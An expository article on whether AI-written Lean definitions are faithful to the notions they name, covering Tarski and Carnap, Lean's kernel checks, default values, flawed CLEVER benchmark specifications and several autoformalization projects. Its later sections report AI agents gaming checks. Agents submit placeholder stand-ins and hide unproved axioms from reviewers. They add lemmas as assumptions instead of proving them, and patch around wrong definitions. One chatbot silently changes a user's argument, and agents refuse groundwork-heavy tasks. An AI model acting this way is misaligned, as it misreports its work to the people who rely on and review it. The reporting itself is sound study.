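# Formal Exactness and Faithfulness in Machine-Formalized Definitions

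## Exact definitions and faithful definitions

A formal definition is written in a language whose rules a computer can check. It is exact because those rules fix its meaning completely, but it may still be the wrong definition. People usually write a definition to capture an idea they already have, such as *prime number* or *continuous function*. The definition is faithful if it means the same as that idea or the text that expresses it. A program that applies the language's rules can establish that a definition is exact, but not that it is faithful.

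The difference now matters in practice because AI systems write formal mathematics in bulk. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) lists the classification of the finite simple groups, the Stacks Project (a very large reference work on algebraic geometry) and Fermat's Last Theorem among the year's results. Guu observes that no single person can read and check the resulting files from end to end.

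Guu illustrates the danger with a toy example. Suppose a library of formal mathematics defines IsPrime(p) to mean that p is a prime number greater than 3, and contains a proof that every such p leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6. The proof is sound, because any number above 3 that leaves remainder 0, 2 or 4 is even, and any that leaves remainder 3 is a multiple of 3, so none of these are prime. But a reader who assumes that IsPrime means "prime" will conclude that the result holds for all primes, which is false for 2 and 3.

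### The programs and the vocabulary

A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions and proofs in a formal language. Lean is the main one currently used for AI-written mathematics. Ono and Zhang, in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields and extensions* (2026), describe it as an interactive theorem prover and functional programming language based on dependent type theory. In such a theory, every expression has a type (the number 7 has the type "natural number"), and a statement is itself a type whose members are its proofs. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type. According to Lean's reference manual, a small component called the kernel does only this checking. The elaborate tools that help users find proofs must all pass their results to the kernel, so a bug in one of those tools cannot make a false theorem pass.

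Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that a large community of volunteers maintains. In February 2026 it held 124,201 definitions, a figure that Commelin (2026), in *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, took from the library's own statistics page. With Mathlib loaded, Guu's toy definition takes two lines:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
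  Nat.Prime p ∧ 3 < p
```

On the first line, `def` begins a definition and `IsPrime` is the new name. `(p : ℕ)` means that the definition applies to a natural number p. `Prop` means that the result is a proposition, which is true or false, rather than a number or a set. The sign `:=` means "is by definition". The second line gives the condition that p is prime in Mathlib's sense and (`∧`) 3 is less than p.

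In Mathlib, the English comment above the definition of `Nat.Prime` describes a natural number `p` that is at least 2 and whose only divisors are `p` and 1. The code itself reads `Irreducible p`, a more general notion from algebra, and a separate theorem, `Nat.prime_def`, connects that code with the familiar description. The comment is only for human readers, so Lean would accept the same code under a comment about triangular numbers. It would also accept every proof about `IsPrime` if someone changed `IsPrime` to an unrelated name throughout.

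Every check passes in Guu's case, since the definition is well formed and the theorem about remainders has a valid proof. As Guu puts it, the kernel checks inference steps only relative to the definitions and assumptions it receives. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, likewise separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Every check it recommends, including the strictest, relies on someone having got the statement right.

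Errors are harder to catch in a definition than in a theorem. A false theorem has no proof for the kernel to accept, but a definition can't be refuted, so its errors show up only later, in other parts of the library. Guu warns that a misreading can spread silently through a library. For instance, once IsPrime is in use, a contributor could correctly prove that no IsPrime number divides 12, and a reader could take this to mean that 12 has no prime factors.

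Autoformalization is the translation of natural-language mathematics into a formal language by an AI system. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, divide it into two tasks. In the narrower task, someone has already stated a theorem faithfully in Lean, and the AI system only has to turn an informal proof into one that Lean accepts. The wider task is to translate a whole text, including its definitions, while preserving the meaning of every part. Even in the narrower task, Lean's acceptance can be misleading. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT-6 a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a bad proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked it to put that argument into Lean. The chatbot corrected the factorization without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted this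 proof, but it gave no support to the user's argument.

### What a definition can be faithful to

What a formal definition is supposed to be faithful to can vary across work on formalization. Often it is the wording of a source text. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, counts a formal statement as faithful if it has the same mathematical meaning as its informal source. The benchmark scores faithfulness separately from the compile rate, the share of outputs that Lean accepts, because the compile rate does not measure it. Checking faithfulness in this sense means comparing two texts.

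The source text can itself be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) draws 227 statements from four open-source university textbooks and keeps their imprecisions. Its release flags 18 of these statements as false as written or as having lost context during extraction. Translating a false sentence faithfully produces a false formal statement, while correcting it follows the author's intent but departs from the text.

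Correcting a definition's wording when formalizing it makes sense only if the wording expresses a notion that experts agree on, as it usually does in mathematics. Suppose a book calls a number prime if it is "divisible only by 1 and itself". Read strictly, the phrase includes the number 1, but no number theorist would think the author meant that. A formal definition that admitted 1 would be faithful to the wording but not to the notion. *Lean Atlas* (2026) judges formalizations by the notion. It uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formalization that passes Lean's type checker but is not equivalent to what the natural-language statement was meant to express.

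No second text settles whether a definition is faithful, but a checker can compare it with competent people's judgments of particular cases, which are nearly as good. For example, 2 and 3 are prime and 1 is not, but IsPrime gives the wrong answer for 2 and 3. The work this takes depends on how many other definitions the definition relies on. Guu points out that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only positive integers, addition, equality and exponentiation, all of which a reader can inspect quickly. Few recent theorems have statements that are so easy to check.

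Outside mathematics, a definition often has to capture a vague concept that experts disagree about or have never had to agree on. For example, scientists say that an experiment "confirms" a hypothesis. The *Methodology* supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gives two exact versions of this idea. Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence E.

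- Absolute confirmation: E confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than some chosen threshold.
- Incremental confirmation: E confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 confirms the disease incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is one half. Lean would accept either definition, and neither mistranslates "confirms", which scientists use in both ways. Carnap, who proposed these definitions, admitted mixing them up in parts of the first edition of a book on the subject. Mixing them up is harmful because some plausible-sounding principles are true of absolute confirmation and others of incremental confirmation, and together they imply that every statement confirms every other.

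Checking whether a formal definition is faithful is harder when it must match an agreed notion than when it must match a source text, and hardest when it must match a vague concept. With a source text, the checker compares two pieces of writing. With an agreed notion, the checker can ask an expert whether particular cases fall under it. With a vague concept, experts disagree about some cases or have no answer for them, so someone has to decide which uses of the word are worth keeping before anyone can judge whether the definition fits.

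### Tarski and Carnap on adequate definitions

Philosophers treated exactness and fit as separate demands well before AI systems wrote definitions. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, asked for a definition of truth that is "materially adequate and formally correct". Formal correctness concerns the construction of the definition. Its author must state which words it may use and which rules it has to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* gives the standard form:

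For all x, True(x) if and only if φ(x),

where φ is a condition in which the word "True" does not occur. A definition that is provably equivalent to one of this form will also do. The ban on "True" inside φ keeps the definition from going in a circle.

Material adequacy requires that the things that satisfy φ be exactly the things we would intuitively count as true. (The encyclopedia notes that "accurate" would be a better translation of Tarski's Polish word, *trafny*.) Tarski wanted the definition to "catch hold of the actual meaning of an old notion" rather than give a familiar word a new meaning, and for truth he supplied a test of whether a definition captures the old one.

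The definition of IsPrime as "p is prime and p > 3" is formally correct, because "IsPrime" does not occur in the condition. It is not materially adequate as a definition of primality, because 2 and 3 are prime but fail the condition. Tarski could set such a strict standard of fit because his definition of truth was for languages with an exactly specified structure. For the languages people speak, he thought the problem itself was "more or less vague" and any solution approximate.

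Carnap started from the vague cases. From 1945 on Carnap used the name *explication* for the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) set four requirements for the new concept. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, trace each of them to Carnap's text:

- Similarity. People can use the new concept in most of the cases in which they have so far used the old one.
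- Exactness. Explicit rules govern its use, for example a definition that places it in a well-constructed system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. It helps in formulating laws: empirical laws if the concept is an empirical one, theorems if it belongs to logic.
- Simplicity. Its definition, or the laws that connect it with other concepts, have a simple form.

All four requirements are matters of degree, as Brun (2015) stresses in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, and several different definitions may meet them well enough. Carnap therefore held that an explication is never right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. His example is the word "fish", which once covered whales in everyday use. Zoologists replaced this concept with one that excludes whales, though people outside zoology, such as fishmongers, can keep using the old one. Carnap counted the change as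 a gain because the narrower concept supports more general laws.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent case. Until 2006 astronomers had no binding definition of "planet", and new discoveries had left them unsure which objects to call planets. The International Astronomical Union then required that a planet orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Of the nine recognized planets, only Pluto failed to meet all three conditions.

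IsPrime is plainly a mistake because mathematicians already have an exact notion of primality, and a definition with that name must agree with it everywhere. IsPrime omits only 2 and 3 out of infinitely many primes. The astronomers' definition of "planet" excluded one planet out of nine, yet the encyclopedia can present it as a largely unproblematic success. Astronomers had no exact notion to match, so they could give up a clear case to get a sharper concept, though how much similarity a definition may give up for fruitfulness is disputed. IsPrime would be a good definition, and a convenient one for theorems about remainders, if it were named "prime greater than 3".

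Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, match Carnap's requirements for an explication with Tarski's conditions on a definition. Exactness and simplicity, which are internal to the new concept, resemble Tarski's formal correctness. Similarity comes close to material adequacy, and fruitfulness has no counterpart in Tarski. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarity is the only one of Carnap's four requirements that refers to the old concept. A reader can judge exactness and simplicity from the new definition alone, and a proof assistant can determine exactness mechanically, but judging similarity also requires knowing what the definition replaced.

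For that reason Carnap put a step before the exact definition. In Brun's account, the person giving an explication first clarifies the old concept informally as far as possible, sorting out ambiguities and describing cases to which it clearly does or does not apply. This work has to use ordinary, inexact language, since the exact terms do not exist yet. Lean code contains only the exact definition that comes afterwards. If an AI system writes a definition of `IsPrime` that excludes 2 and 3, and no one has noted down that they should count, a reader cannot tell from the file whether the exclusion is an error or a choice.

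## What a proof assistant checks when it accepts a definition

Lean parses a definition, elaborates it and checks it in the kernel before anyone can use it, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. The toy definition of IsPrime as "prime and greater than 3" passes all three stages.

### From text to a checked definition

Parsing turns the characters of a file into a tree that records how the symbols group together. In `Nat.Prime p ∧ 3 < p`, the parser groups `3 < p` and not `p ∧ 3` because it follows fixed rules of precedence, like the ones that make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 14. Parsing fails if the author forgets to close a bracket. If the author forgets a whole pair of brackets, the formula usually still parses, but it may mean something else.

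Elaboration translates the tree into Lean's core language and fills in what the author left implicit. The sign `<` can stand for the order on the natural numbers, the real numbers or many other types, and `3` can belong to any of these types too. Because the author declared `p : ℕ`, the elaborator settles on the natural numbers for both. The result is roughly this:

```lean
fun (p : ℕ) => And (Nat.Prime p) (@LT.lt ℕ instLTNat 3 p)
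```

`fun (p : ℕ) =>` forms a function of p, `And` is the full name of `∧`, and `@LT.lt ℕ instLTNat` is "less than" with its type and ordering spelled out. The proof assistant's interpretation of notation can surprise an author. For example, `/` between two natural numbers becomes division that discards the remainder, so 7 / 2 is 3.

The kernel then checks that the body has the declared type. For IsPrime, it confirms that `Nat.Prime p` and `3 < p` are propositions and that `And` combines two propositions into one. This check covers only the type, so Lean would reject the body `p + 3`, which is a number, but accept `100 < p` or `p = p`. The elaborator normally catches a wrong type first, and the kernel checks again in case the elaborator has a bug. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel in Rust and in Lean itself to compare the results.

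Recursive definitions, which refer to themselves, have to meet a further condition. Suppose Lean accepted this one:

```lean
def f (n : ℕ) : ℕ := f n + 1
```

Then f(0) would equal f(0) + 1, and subtracting f(0) from both sides would give 0 = 1. To prevent this, Lean requires a recursive function to terminate on every input. Its core language allows recursion only through *recursors*, which for natural numbers compute each value from the value for the number before, starting at 0. The factorial fits this pattern, since n! is n times (n − 1)!, but `f` does not, because it calls itself on the same number. For more complicated patterns, Lean needs a proof that some quantity gets smaller with every call. It finds many of these proofs automatically, and the user has to supply the rest. Every function that the elaborator can translate into recursors terminates, so the kernel needs no termination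 check of its own.

Inductive types have to meet a different condition. An author introduces an inductive type by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build its members. The natural numbers have two constructors: zero, and the successor of a natural number. Lean's *Inductive Types*, another chapter of the manual, gives an example that the kernel rejects:

```lean
inductive Bad where
  | bad : (Bad → Bad) → Bad
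```

Here the constructor `bad` turns any function f from Bad to Bad into a member of Bad. This leads to a contradiction because Lean provides induction for every inductive type. Induction proves that all members have a property by showing that each member has it if its components do. The components of `bad f` are the values of f, and there is at least one, f(`bad f`). If a property is true of nothing, assuming that all the values of f have it is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so under that assumption `bad f` has the property too. By induction, every member of Bad has the property, so Bad has no members. But `bad` applied to the identity function is a member. Lean prevents this with a rule called strict positivity, which forbids a constructor from taking a function whose inputs include the new type. The rule also excludes some harmless types.

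### Why axioms can introduce a contradiction

An ordinary definition like `IsPrime` only abbreviates something Lean could already express. A reader can unfold it by replacing `IsPrime 7` with `Nat.Prime 7 ∧ 3 < 7`, and can do the same throughout a proof until the name is gone. So anyone who could prove a contradiction using `IsPrime` could also prove it without `IsPrime`. *Design*, a document about an early version of Lean, states the general rule that adding definitions or theorems cannot make a consistent environment inconsistent.

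Inductive types do extend the logic, which is why the kernel restricts them. In a forum post, Buzzard (2021) explained that the `inductive` keyword lets users add new types but is not strong enough to let them prove something false. The `axiom` keyword is strong enough. An axiom has a name and a type but no body, so there is nothing to unfold and nothing for the kernel to check against the type. Lean's *Axioms* warns that a single false axiom is enough to prove any statement at all. This one proves that 0 = 1:

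```lean
axiom bad_axiom : False
theorem zero_eq_one : 0 = 1 := bad_axiom.elim
```

`False` is a proposition that has no proofs. A definition of type `False` would need a proof of `False` as its body, but an axiom of that type needs no proof, and every other statement follows from it.

A more tempting mistake would be to add `IsPrime 2` as an axiom after noticing that IsPrime leaves out 2. This would make the library inconsistent, because the axiom unfolds to the claim that 2 is prime and 3 < 2. Changing the definition would have been safe. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, but the command `#print axioms` lists the ones that a theorem depends on. The list also shows any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof or expression, which Lean treats as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference recommends checking that the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

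All this assumes that the kernel has no bugs, and it has had some. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled certain inductive types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. The Lean Language Reference's September release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), mention fixes for three soundness problems found through adversarial testing with AI. Also, as of January 2026, no one had formalized the proof that Lean's logic is sound, according to the talk abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). These problems affect how far one can trust a proof in Lean, but not whether a definition is faithful.

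### Three senses of "consistent"

When people call a definition consistent, they may mean any of three things:

- The system stays free of contradiction: no one can use the definition to prove `False`.
- Something satisfies the definition.
- The right things satisfy the definition, so that it is faithful to the intended notion.

IsPrime is consistent in the first two senses, since it is an ordinary definition and 5 satisfies it. It is not faithful, because it leaves out 2 and 3. Lean's checks on definitions are meant only to keep the system free of contradiction.

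Lean even accepts definitions that nothing can satisfy. In Lean, a *structure* bundles several pieces of data, and some of the pieces can be proofs. For example, the manual defines a palindrome as a string together with a proof that the string is the same when reversed. The following structure bundles a natural number n with a proof that n is less than itself:

```lean
structure Impossible where
  n : ℕ
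  h : n < n
```

The kernel accepts it because `n < n` is a well-formed proposition, whether or not anyone can prove it. No number is less than itself, so no one can construct a member of `Impossible`. The system remains consistent because Lean allows types without members, such as `False`. A contradiction would arise only if someone added an axiom asserting that `Impossible` has a member.

Theorems about `Impossible` are easy to prove:

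```lean
theorem always_37 (x : Impossible) : x.n = 37 :=
  absurd x.h (Nat.lt_irrefl x.n)
```

The theorem states that the number in every member of `Impossible` is 37. The proof uses a contradiction between `x.h`, the statement that the number is less than itself, and the library's theorem that no number is less than itself. The same argument proves that the number is never 37. Both theorems are vacuous, meaning they are true only because `Impossible` has no members.

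The problem is obvious in this example, but a structure for a serious mathematical object can have a dozen conditions, two of which conflict without anyone noticing. Its author could then prove many theorems about objects that don't exist. Constructing one object that meets all the conditions rules this out, but it doesn't guarantee that the definition is faithful. `IsPrime 5` is easy to prove even though `IsPrime` is unfaithful.

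### Default values

A Lean function has to return a value for every input of its declared type. Division of real numbers takes any two real numbers, so 1 / 0 must have a value, even though it is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Mathlib sets it to 0. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so 3 − 5 is also set to 0. These are called default values.

Conventions such as 1 / 0 = 0 do not lead to a contradiction. The usual argument against dividing by zero is that if 1 / 0 = 0, then multiplying both sides by 0 gives 1 = 0 × 0 = 0. This relies on the rule that (a / b) × b = a, which Mathlib proves only for b ≠ 0.

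Library designers choose default values because the alternatives are awkward. If division required a proof that the divisor is not zero, every formula with a fraction would need such a proof. If division returned either a number or a marker for "undefined", authors would have to handle the undefined case before adding 1 to a quotient. With a default value, authors can write fractions much as they do on paper, and only the theorems that need a nonzero divisor have to assume one. For example, (a + b) / c = a / c + b / c holds without that assumption, because both sides are 0 when c is 0.

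The drawback is that a formula can look familiar but mean something different. Suppose someone defines a match as a draw if m − n = 0, where m and n are the two teams' scores. This definition is correct if m and n are integers, but if they are natural numbers, it counts a 3–5 match as a draw because 3 − 5 is 0. Mathlib's derivative carries a similar risk because it is 0 wherever a function has no derivative.

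Mathematicians disagree about how much these conventions matter. In *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Chow (2025) warned that making Mathlib the final authority on definitions could force Lean's idiosyncrasies on everyone. Kevin Buzzard had suggested that Mathlib should become the canonical reference for mathematics. James Hanson argued in the same thread that it cannot, and gave 1 / 0 = 0 as one of several reasons. To judge a particular definition, a reader needs to check whether any expression in it can take a default value, and what the definition requires when that happens.

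### Wrong specifications that Lean accepts

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, looked for errors of this kind in CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write programs in Lean and prove them correct. Each of its 161 problems describes a function in English and comes with a reference specification, a formal definition of what counts as a correct program. People wrote these specifications, so the errors in them are not AI errors.

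An AI system working on CLEVER first writes its own specification from the English description and tries to prove it equivalent to the reference specification. It then writes a program and tries to prove that it meets the reference. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the whole benchmark and asked them to report problems that made a proof impossible. The audit found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

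Of the 161 references, 80 are flawed, and in 48 of those (30% of the total) the error came from a known hazard of writing in Lean. The counts below add up to 50 because two references contain two hazards each.

| Hazard | References affected |
|---|---|
| "And" where the author needed "if … then" | 15 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 |
| A requirement that extends to inputs where nothing can meet it | 7 |
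| Natural-number subtraction or division that loses information | 4 |
| A default value for a position outside a list or string | 4 |
| Mismatched number types | 3 |
| An "or" that is trivially true | 3 |
| A "there exists" that is trivially true | 2 |

The most common hazard is treating a condition on the input as a requirement on the program. In one problem, the program must compute a remainder modulo p, which makes sense only if p is positive. The specification should require the correct remainder only when p is positive, but the reference required both that p be positive and that the result be correct. No program can meet this requirement when p is 0, because a program does not choose its input.

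Missing parentheses can have the opposite effect and let every program pass. Suppose an author wants to say that the result r is 0 if the list xs is empty, and a member of xs if it is not:

```lean
xs = [] → r = 0 ∧ xs ≠ [] → r ∈ xs
```

In Lean, `∧` binds more tightly than `→`, so this means that r is a member of xs if xs is empty, r is 0, and xs is *not* empty. That is true for any r, because xs cannot be both empty and not empty. One of CLEVER's references failed in the same way, by chaining together two contradictory conditions on length.

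Default values account for only 8 of the 80 flawed references, counting both the lossy arithmetic and the out-of-range positions. One of the eight is for a function that counts vowels. Its specification looks up a character in the string, and for an empty string Lean returns the default character, "A". Since "A" is a vowel, the specification requires something of the count that no program can satisfy.

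Thirty-four of the flawed references misstate the problem, including two that also contain a Lean hazard. For example, one specification for an encryption function shifts the letters in the wrong direction, so it describes decryption.

Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. Claude proved that a program met the specification in 34 of the 81 flawed problems (the 80 above and one with a faulty helper function), GPT-5.4 did so in 33 and Kimi in 24. Those proofs are valid, but they show that the programs meet an incorrect specification.

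Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be vacuous. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has the form

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)),

which states that a program f meets specification P on all inputs exactly when it meets specification Q on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every f and the theorem is true, even if P and Q are about quite different things. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit, and the benchmark's scoring accepts them.

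The specifications that Claude wrote, by contrast, mostly erred by omitting requirements and rarely fell into Lean's traps. Claude found 10 faulty specifications among its own 161 in a first run, and 2 after it received written guidelines. These lower counts rest mainly on Claude's own judgment, which Sosso and colleagues inspected, whereas CLEVER's authors confirmed the errors in the references.

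### Files that compile without the intended content

A file can also compile when the definition or theorem it should contain is missing. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a system that translates theorems from research papers into Lean and then tries to determine whether they are new. At first the system counted a translation as successful if the file compiled. Porto kept finding files that met the criterion without the intended content, and tightened the criterion or the instructions to the AI model in response. Five kinds of failure appeared in turn:

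1. The file was empty. In the first run, this was true of all five files.
2. The file contained a placeholder, `def CongruentNumber := True`. A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right triangle with rational sides, such as 6, the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The placeholder mentions neither triangles nor numbers.
3. The file defined congruent numbers correctly but left out the theorem about them.
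4. The body of an auxiliary definition was `sorry`, so the definition had a name and a type but no content.
5. The original theorem stated that two conditions were equivalent, and the file stated only that one implied the other.

Porto concludes that no check on the form of a file can establish that it means the same as the original, and that human review is therefore necessary. Five failures in one developer's system are weak evidence for a claim about every possible automatic test, but they do show that simple checks catch some failures and miss others. A program can easily detect an empty file, and `#print axioms` reveals a `sorry` inside a definition. The placeholder for congruent numbers contains no `sorry` and depends on no axioms. However, trying to state that 6 is a congruent number and 1 is not would fail, because the placeholder does not take a number as input.

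## How machine-written definitions miss the intended notion

A placeholder like Porto's `CongruentNumber := True` is easy to spot because it has no content. Other unfaithful definitions look much like the right one but may lack a single condition or describe a simpler object under the same name.

### A rule for "for all" that lost its conditions

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report an error of this kind from their work on LCS-Bench, a benchmark based on Jean Gallier's textbook *Logic for Computer Science*. They used AI agents, models that can edit files and run programs over many steps, to turn the book into a Lean library of 4,076 declarations (definitions, theorems and other named items). The library does not use Mathlib, so the agents had to define even basic notions such as "formula" and "proof".

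The work had four stages. First, the researchers converted the book to text, redrew its diagrams by hand and labeled each definition and theorem. Second, an agent listed the book's concepts and planned a Lean counterpart for each. Third, agents wrote the definitions and then the theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Last, agents tried to fill in the proofs, and when a proof kept failing, they looked for a counterexample. The finished library supplies the benchmark's reference answers, and a program compares each submission with them. The best models score about 20% on the benchmark.

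The error was in Definition 5.4.1, which gives rules for proofs in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". In Lean, each rule became a constructor of an inductive type whose members are the proofs. The rule for proving a "for all" statement, slightly simplified, is:

If the assumptions prove A(y), then they prove "for all x, A(x)".

Mathematicians reason this way all the time. To show that every multiple of 4 is even, they take an arbitrary multiple of 4, call it y, and show that y is even. The argument covers every multiple of 4 because it uses no other information about y. The textbook guarantees this with two side conditions:

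- The eigenvariable condition: y does not occur free in the assumptions or the conclusion. A variable is free if no "for all" or "there exists" governs it.
- The free-for condition: when y replaces x in A, it does not fall under a "for all y" or "there exists y" that is already inside A.

The agent's first version had neither condition. Without the eigenvariable condition, someone could assume that y is even and generalize to conclude that every number is even. If y is 2, the assumption is true but the conclusion is false.

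The free-for condition prevents a subtler mistake. Let A(x) be "for every y, if y is even, then x is even". This is false when x is 3, because 2 is even and 3 is not. Replacing x with y gives "for every y, if y is even, then y is even", which is trivially true because the "for every y" now binds the new y, which was meant to stand for an arbitrary number. The rule then yields the false statement "for every x and every y, if y is even, then x is even".

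Lean accepted the rule because a constructor without these conditions is still well formed. The Lean file describes the textbook's logic, but Lean does not use that logic to check proofs, so a bad rule in it creates no contradiction in Lean.

The error showed only when an agent tried to prove a later theorem. A proof about everything the rules can derive has to cover each rule, and the agent repeatedly failed to prove the cases for this one. Soundness, the theorem that the rules prove only statements that are true under every interpretation, illustrates why this can happen. With the side conditions missing, soundness is false, so it cannot be proved. According to Feng and colleagues, the agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can settle this by tracing which definitions the failing cases depend on.

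Other theorems would not have exposed the error. Completeness, for example, means that every statement true under all interpretations has a proof. Removing conditions from a rule only adds proofs, so completeness still holds.

Feng and colleagues attribute the omission to the length of Definition 5.4.1, which states the eigenvariable condition at the end. Agents also leave out whole parts of long definitions. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used agents to formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. The textbook's Definition 312A introduces three related quantities through four equations, but the Lean version defines only one quantity.

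### Conditions that are missed, too loose or too strict

Sometimes the book states the missing condition pages before the definition. One section of Gallier's book opens by restricting which connectives (words such as "and" and "not") its formulas may contain. The book's definition of a formula allows more, so the Lean library needs a second type for the restricted formulas. Suppose the section excluded "if and only if". An agent that missed the restriction would then count "P if and only if P" as a formula, but no rule would apply to it, and completeness would be false. The researchers marked such assumptions by hand before the agents wrote any Lean, but missed assumptions were still one of the three main reasons that experts had to intervene. As with the rule for "for all", the mistake often surfaced only when a theorem turned out to be unprovable.

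A condition can also be present but so loose that unintended objects satisfy it. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a system of agents called AutoformBot on 26 textbooks and asked mathematicians who know Lean to review the result for one of them, on combinatorics. The reviewers found a definition of "eigenvector" that was too loose. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v for which Mv = λv, where the number λ is called the eigenvalue. The Lean definition required only the equation, which the zero vector satisfies for every matrix and every λ because both sides are 0. If someone then defined an eigenvalue as a number that has an eigenvector, every number would be an eigenvalue of every matrix. The reviewers rejected the theorem that uses this definition, although their main objection was that its proof relied on an unproved axiom.

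Loose conditions make later theorems easier to prove, so they are less likely than missed assumptions to cause a visible failure. Feng and colleagues cataloged 13 kinds of unfaithfulness that they had found in their own library and reverted. One kind is replacing a specific object with the claim that some object exists. For instance, a textbook might state that a particular procedure finds a proof, while the Lean version states only that a proof exists.

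Fixing a loose definition can make it too strict. The same catalog includes "silent strengthening", in which a condition added to exclude an unintended object also narrows what the textbook claimed. Meek and colleagues found extra conditions in the Lean versions of Definitions 530B and 530C, which the textbook states without restriction. One of them limits the definitions to explicit methods, which compute each new value directly from known ones, and so excludes methods that must solve an equation at each step.

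In the extreme case, nothing satisfies the definition. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports an AI-written formalization of results in geometry and warns that there may be no manifold that meets the formalization's definitions. Its main theorems would then be vacuous. No one had yet ruled this out by constructing the known examples in Lean.

An extra condition can also hide a missing proof. Suppose a textbook proves that every group with a prime number of elements is cyclic, meaning that one element generates the whole group. An agent could define a structure for such groups and list "is cyclic" among its conditions. The theorem would then follow in one line. Because the theorem is true, the structure would still describe exactly the right groups, but the library would contain no proof that they are cyclic. AutoformBot's instructions forbid this: anything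 the textbook calls a theorem or lemma must be a separate theorem in Lean, never a condition in a structure.

The same thing happens with the assumptions of theorems. Ilin (2026) calls it "hypothesis creep" in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*. The agent tended to add difficult lemmas to the main theorem's assumptions instead of proving them, until the theorem had 42 assumptions. The final version has 12, although part of the reduction came from bundling 15 assumptions into a single structure.

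Finally, even when every condition in a definition corresponds to one in the source, a condition can have the wrong meaning in Lean. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026), a library function's default value distorts a hypothesis that corresponds to one in the source. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize large bodies of group theory, tells its reviewing agents to look for Mathlib notions that differ subtly from the intended ones.

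### Simple stand-ins for difficult objects

Some definitions replace the intended object altogether. Rammal and colleagues found that agents sometimes oversimplified the definition of a complex object, such as a manifold or a scheme, on which much of a textbook depends. A manifold is a space that looks flat close up, as the surface of a sphere does. A scheme is the basic object of modern algebraic geometry and takes considerable preparation to define.

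Suppose an agent defined a manifold as an open region of flat space. Every such region is a manifold, but the definition excludes the sphere, one of the main examples. It also makes false statements provable. A single coordinate map covers any open region of flat space, so the agent could prove that a single map covers every manifold, even though the sphere needs more than one. The error would carry over to every later statement about manifolds. Rammal and colleagues call this kind of failure particularly disruptive because it can contaminate so many statements.

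Agents tend to use stand-ins where the proper definition takes a lot of work. Rammal and colleagues also saw agents refuse tasks that needed a lot of groundwork, such as developing differential forms on manifolds. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), an earlier project on a combinatorics textbook, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues found agents using the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, as a placeholder for a complicated map.

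AutoformBot used two defenses against such substitutions. Reviewing agents compared each contribution with the textbook rather than with the writing agent's comments. A separate program searched the library for ten suspicious patterns, such as a definition whose body is `True` or a class of structures with no example in the project. The program can catch crude stand-ins, but none of the ten patterns concerns a missing condition like "nonzero". Stricter reviewing reduced the problem, but agents then hid unproved axioms in less obvious places.

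### Patching around a wrong definition

Agents in LCS-Bench that inherited a wrong definition usually worked around it instead of correcting it. An agent might add an assumption to its own theorem so that the proof would go through, and the next agent would then build on that theorem. Feng and colleagues report that these workarounds accumulated until the only remedy was to discard everything that depended on the original mistake. One such mistake they cite was in the rule for "for all".

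Gloeckle and colleagues saw something similar with the Bender–Knuth involutions, the hardest part of their textbook to formalize. These maps act on tableaux, arrangements of numbers in rows and columns where the numbers never decrease along a row and always increase down a column. For a given k, the map exchanges the roles of k and k + 1, except where a k sits directly above a k + 1. It leaves those pairs unchanged because changing only one of the two numbers would put the same number twice in a column. The textbook takes five pages to define the map and prove that it works.

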